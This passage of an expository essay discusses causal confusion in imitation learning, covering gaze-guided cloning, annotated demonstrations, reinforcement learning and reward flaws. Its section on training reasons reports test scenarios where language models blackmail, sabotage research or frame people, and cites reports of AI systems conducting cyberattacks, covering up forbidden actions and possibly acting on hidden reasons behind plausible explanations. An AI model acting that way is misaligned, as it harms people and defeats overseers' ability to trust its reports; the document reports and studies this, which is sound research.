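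OREO might still weaken a tacit rule by accident. When it hides the brake lights ahead, the clone has to predict the driver's braking from other cues, such as a closing gap, which predicts it well in ordinary traffic. But the clone might still keep its speed behind a car with a broken brake light, because in nearly all the recordings drivers do not brake when the lights ahead are visible and off. The experiments did not test this.

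### Recording where people look

OREO hides useful and useless objects alike because it has no information about which ones matter. The demonstrator's eye movements can supply some of that information. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where people looked while they played Atari games and drove in CARLA, then trained clones to respond most strongly to those places.

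For each frame, the program builds a map with a bright spot where the person was looking and fainter spots for earlier and later glances. In the Atari games, a glance three frames away counts about a third as much as the current one ($0.7^3 \approx 0.34$). The map includes later glances because people often look next at something that is about to matter. Training then minimizes

$$\ell(\pi(o_i), a_i) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\,\lVert m(o_i) - g_i \rVert^2$$

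averaged over the recordings. The first term is the ordinary cloning loss. In the second, $g_i$ is the gaze map, $m(o_i)$ is a map of where the clone's image network is most active, and $M$ is the number of points in the map. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the match matters. The clone does not need gaze data when it acts.

The table shows the average improvement over plain cloning across 15 Atari games.

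| Method | Normal games | Games showing the previous action |
|---|---|---|
| OREO | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| Dropout guided by gaze | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| GABRIL with OREO | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| GABRIL with gaze-guided dropout | 22.7% | 32.7% |

GABRIL helped most when there was a planted correlate to ignore. Without one, it merely matched OREO. No method was best in every game. In CARLA, the researchers chose ten tasks that seemed likely to produce causal confusion. On these tasks, GABRIL improved on plain cloning by 8.2% on routes from the demonstrations and 8.5% on new ones. The abstract's much larger figures, 179% and 76%, are for GABRIL's gain relative to the gains of other methods.

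The method requires an eye tracker, which is harder to use when the demonstrator can move around freely. It may not need gaze data for every recording, since clones still did reasonably well in two games with only 20% of the data. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say that the method does not address the copycat problem. They also note that experts sometimes look at distractions, although their mathematical argument assumes that gaze does not respond to irrelevant things.

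Gaze tracking has an advantage over interviews because the demonstrator does not have to explain anything. But a driver who relies on brake lights probably looks at them, so GABRIL would train the clone to respond to them more strongly. Gaze also shows where a person looked but not what they noticed there. A driver looking at the back of the car ahead could be watching its brake lights or judging its apparent size.

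### Asking people what matters

In their method, CIVIL, Dai and colleagues ask demonstrators to attach small printed markers to important objects and to talk about the task while demonstrating it, with phrases such as "pick up the cup". A vision program finds the objects they mention or mark, and the robot trains on images in which everything else is black. A second network then learns to extract the same information from complete images, so the robot no longer needs markers or comments.

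To test whether the extra effort was worthwhile, the researchers gave ten students two five-minute rounds to teach a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. The students recorded about 11 demonstrations when they only demonstrated, and about nine when they also used markers and speech. The researchers pooled the recordings and trained robots on about seven minutes of each kind. The robots trained with markers and speech succeeded in over 77% of tests, compared with about 40% for plain cloning. They failed to pick up the cup in 15% of tests, compared with 48% for plain cloning.

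The result is based on nine test scenarios with three trained robots per method. Eight of the ten students had used robots before, which may have helped them guess what a robot needs to know. The simulated tests also gave CIVIL extra information. In one, the demonstrations showed a red block only at the sides of a table, but CIVIL had also trained on images of the block in random places, labeled with its position. CIVIL almost always picked up the block from the center too, while the other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time.

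These results are consistent with the evidence that people misreport their reasons. The students had to name objects, and putting a cup under a coffee machine obviously involves both. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. CIVIL assumes that people know what matters, but Dai and colleagues acknowledge that subconscious visual cues are hard to put into words. A driver could correctly mark the car ahead as important, and the clone could still learn to watch that car's lights.

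A wrong answer might even help. Suppose the driver sincerely but wrongly says that they brake according to distance, and the engineer gives the clone only distances and speeds. In ordinary traffic, the gap usually closes when the lights come on, so the clone can predict most of the driver's braking from the gap. It would then brake for a fallen branch too. Although the driver is wrong about how they brake, their answer describes how they should brake, and people who guess at their reasons may often name good ones. This is only a hypothesis, and a plausible but irrelevant answer would make the clone worse.

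### Practice after imitation

Reinforcement learning can correct both kinds of rule because it changes the policy based on the results of its actions. A clone that keeps hitting unlit obstacles loses reward, whatever its demonstrator would have done. Reinforcement learning also lets the clone learn how to act without a cue that only the demonstrator could see. Developers therefore often use imitation to get a policy that works reasonably well, then improve it through trial and error.

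Robotics companies disagree about how useful human demonstrations are for training robots. *China's robotics sector is split on how to best train machines* (Gordon, 2026) describes an argument between two founders at a conference in Macau in December 2026. Tianlan Shao of Mech-Mind Robotics, which makes vision systems and software for industrial robots, called the idea that robots learn from human behavior "a hoax". Shao said that 99% of what impressive robots can do comes from elsewhere, and pointed out that chess programs did not need human games. Michael Hsu of PaXini AI, which makes touch sensors, replied that recorded human actions are the "fastest way" to train a machine and that reinforcement learning is "a very slow way".

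Neither founder gave test results for these claims in the article. Gordon reports that most companies train humanoid robots by imitation and use reinforcement learning mainly for walking and balance, which robots can easily practice in simulation. Chess is similar, since a program can play millions of games and the rules determine who won. Handling a wet cup or caring for an elderly person is harder to simulate and to score. Shao's argument is therefore strongest for tasks that are easy to practice and score, and Hsu's is strongest for the rest. People are not always the best model, as Shao says, but a company without a usable reward may have nothing better to train its robots on.

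Even with unlimited practice, the reward determines whether a rule survives. Suppose a trip includes an exception with probability $p$, the brake-light rule then causes a crash with a penalty of $C$ points, and a more careful policy avoids the crash but costs $d$ points per trip in needless braking. Reinforcement learning favors the careful policy if

$$pC > d$$

If $p$ is 1 in 1,000 and $d$ is 0.2, a penalty of 100 points gives an expected loss of 0.1 per trip, so training would keep the rule. A penalty of 1,000 points gives a loss of 1, and training would drop it. The car would also have to meet enough exceptions to learn from them, and they occur on average once per 1,000 trips.

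A faulty reward can also create new shortcuts. If the crash detector registers only other vehicles, hitting a branch is not penalized, and training may remove any caution about branches that the clone had learned from people. A penalty for hard braking, added for passengers' comfort, could train the car to keep going whenever it is unsure. The demonstrators never had these habits, so comparing the clone with them would not reveal where the habits came from.

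Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report a related problem in *Teaching Claude Why*. They wanted to train Anthropic's language model Claude on good responses to ethical dilemmas. Selecting responses with a preference model that Anthropic used to provide rewards in reinforcement learning worked worse than keeping those in which the assistant behaved properly. The researchers think the preference model's scores were unreliable for these dilemmas. The experiment used the scores only to filter examples, but using them as a reward would have meant training on the same unreliable scores.

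### Teaching the reasons along with the behavior

A recorded action can fit many rules. If an assistant refuses to blackmail someone in a test, a model that copies the refusal might learn that blackmail is wrong, or only that it should refuse in stories like this one. Kutasov and colleagues tested whether including the reasons for an action helps. Their tests put a model in fictional situations where it could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

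They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving properly in similar dilemmas. For a second dataset, they gave the assistant extra instructions that made it more likely to discuss its values and ethics in its answer, then deleted the instructions before training. In a third dataset, the user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Claude drafted this advice and then rewrote it to match Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should act and why.

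| Training data | Misbehavior in the tests |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Dilemmas with the right action | 15% |
| Dilemmas with the right action and ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| The same, with about 85 million tokens instead of 30 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users, 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | 19% |

Training on correct actions alone helped only a little, even though the training dilemmas closely resembled the tests. Training on advice worked far better with much less data, although the advice looked quite different from the tests. Advice training also led to better results in a separate automated audit, whereas training directly on dilemmas did not reliably help outside the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, was trained on such dilemmas and almost never used blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far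 more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

The experiments don't fully separate the effect of reasons from that of better answers. The extra instructions and the rewriting may have improved the responses in other ways, such as by making them more careful or consistent. Differences in the number of examples don't explain the result, because Kutasov and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 examples per dataset. The "reasons" were explanations addressed to the user, and the training data included no private reasoning by the model.

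The deleted instructions were a hidden cue, since the assistant that wrote the examples acted on them and the model in training never saw them. The researchers hid them deliberately because they wanted the model to behave as if the instructions were always present. The reasons also did not depend on anyone remembering why they had acted. Those for the advice came from a written standard, so they could be good reasons even if they had not caused the original answer. To do the same for driving, a company would first have to write down what good driving requires, and cloning is most attractive when nobody has done that.

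Such training has not ended misbehavior. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, now works on explaining such behavior, detecting it as it happens, and predicting how training will affect models' alignment.

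Kutasov and colleagues found that some training data generalize much better than others, and these incidents do not contradict that. But the researchers used a few kinds of test on older models, and a low rate of misbehavior on those tests does not rule out misbehavior in real use. Lindsey adds that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model could therefore learn to give good reasons while something else determines what it does, and reading its explanations would not reveal this.

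### When is the rule worth keeping?

Some rules do more good than harm, and removing them makes ordinary performance worse. Brake lights come on before the gap has visibly closed. Suppose two cars are traveling at 25 meters per second, 30 meters apart, and the one in front starts to slow by 6 meters per second every second. While the second car keeps its speed, the gap shrinks by

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 6 \times t^2$$

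meters in $t$ seconds. That is 0.75 meters after half a second, or 2.5% of the gap, and 3 meters after a full second, or 10%. If a clone needs a 10% change to be sure that the gap is closing, ignoring the lights would delay its braking by a second, in which it would travel 25 meters.

Similarly, the driving clones that steered toward route markers strayed from the route more often after researchers weakened that shortcut. OREO's lower score in Asterix may also come from hiding things the clone needed to see, though Park and colleagues do not say so.

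For brake lights, adding a second rule would be better than removing the first. A clone that brakes when the lights ahead come on or the gap closes would keep the early warning and also stop for a fallen branch. It would still brake needlessly when the driver ahead only rests a foot on the pedal, but that is usually less harmful than a collision. People may rely on a single cue because they can attend to only a few things at once. A car with radar can measure the gap continuously, so it has less reason to rely on one cue.

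When teaching the clone a better rule is too expensive, a company can instead limit where it uses the clone. The brake-light rule works far better on the commute than on a forest road at night, so keeping the car off forest roads would avoid most of the exceptions without retraining. The company would lose those trips, and a dog or a fallen branch could still turn up on the commute.
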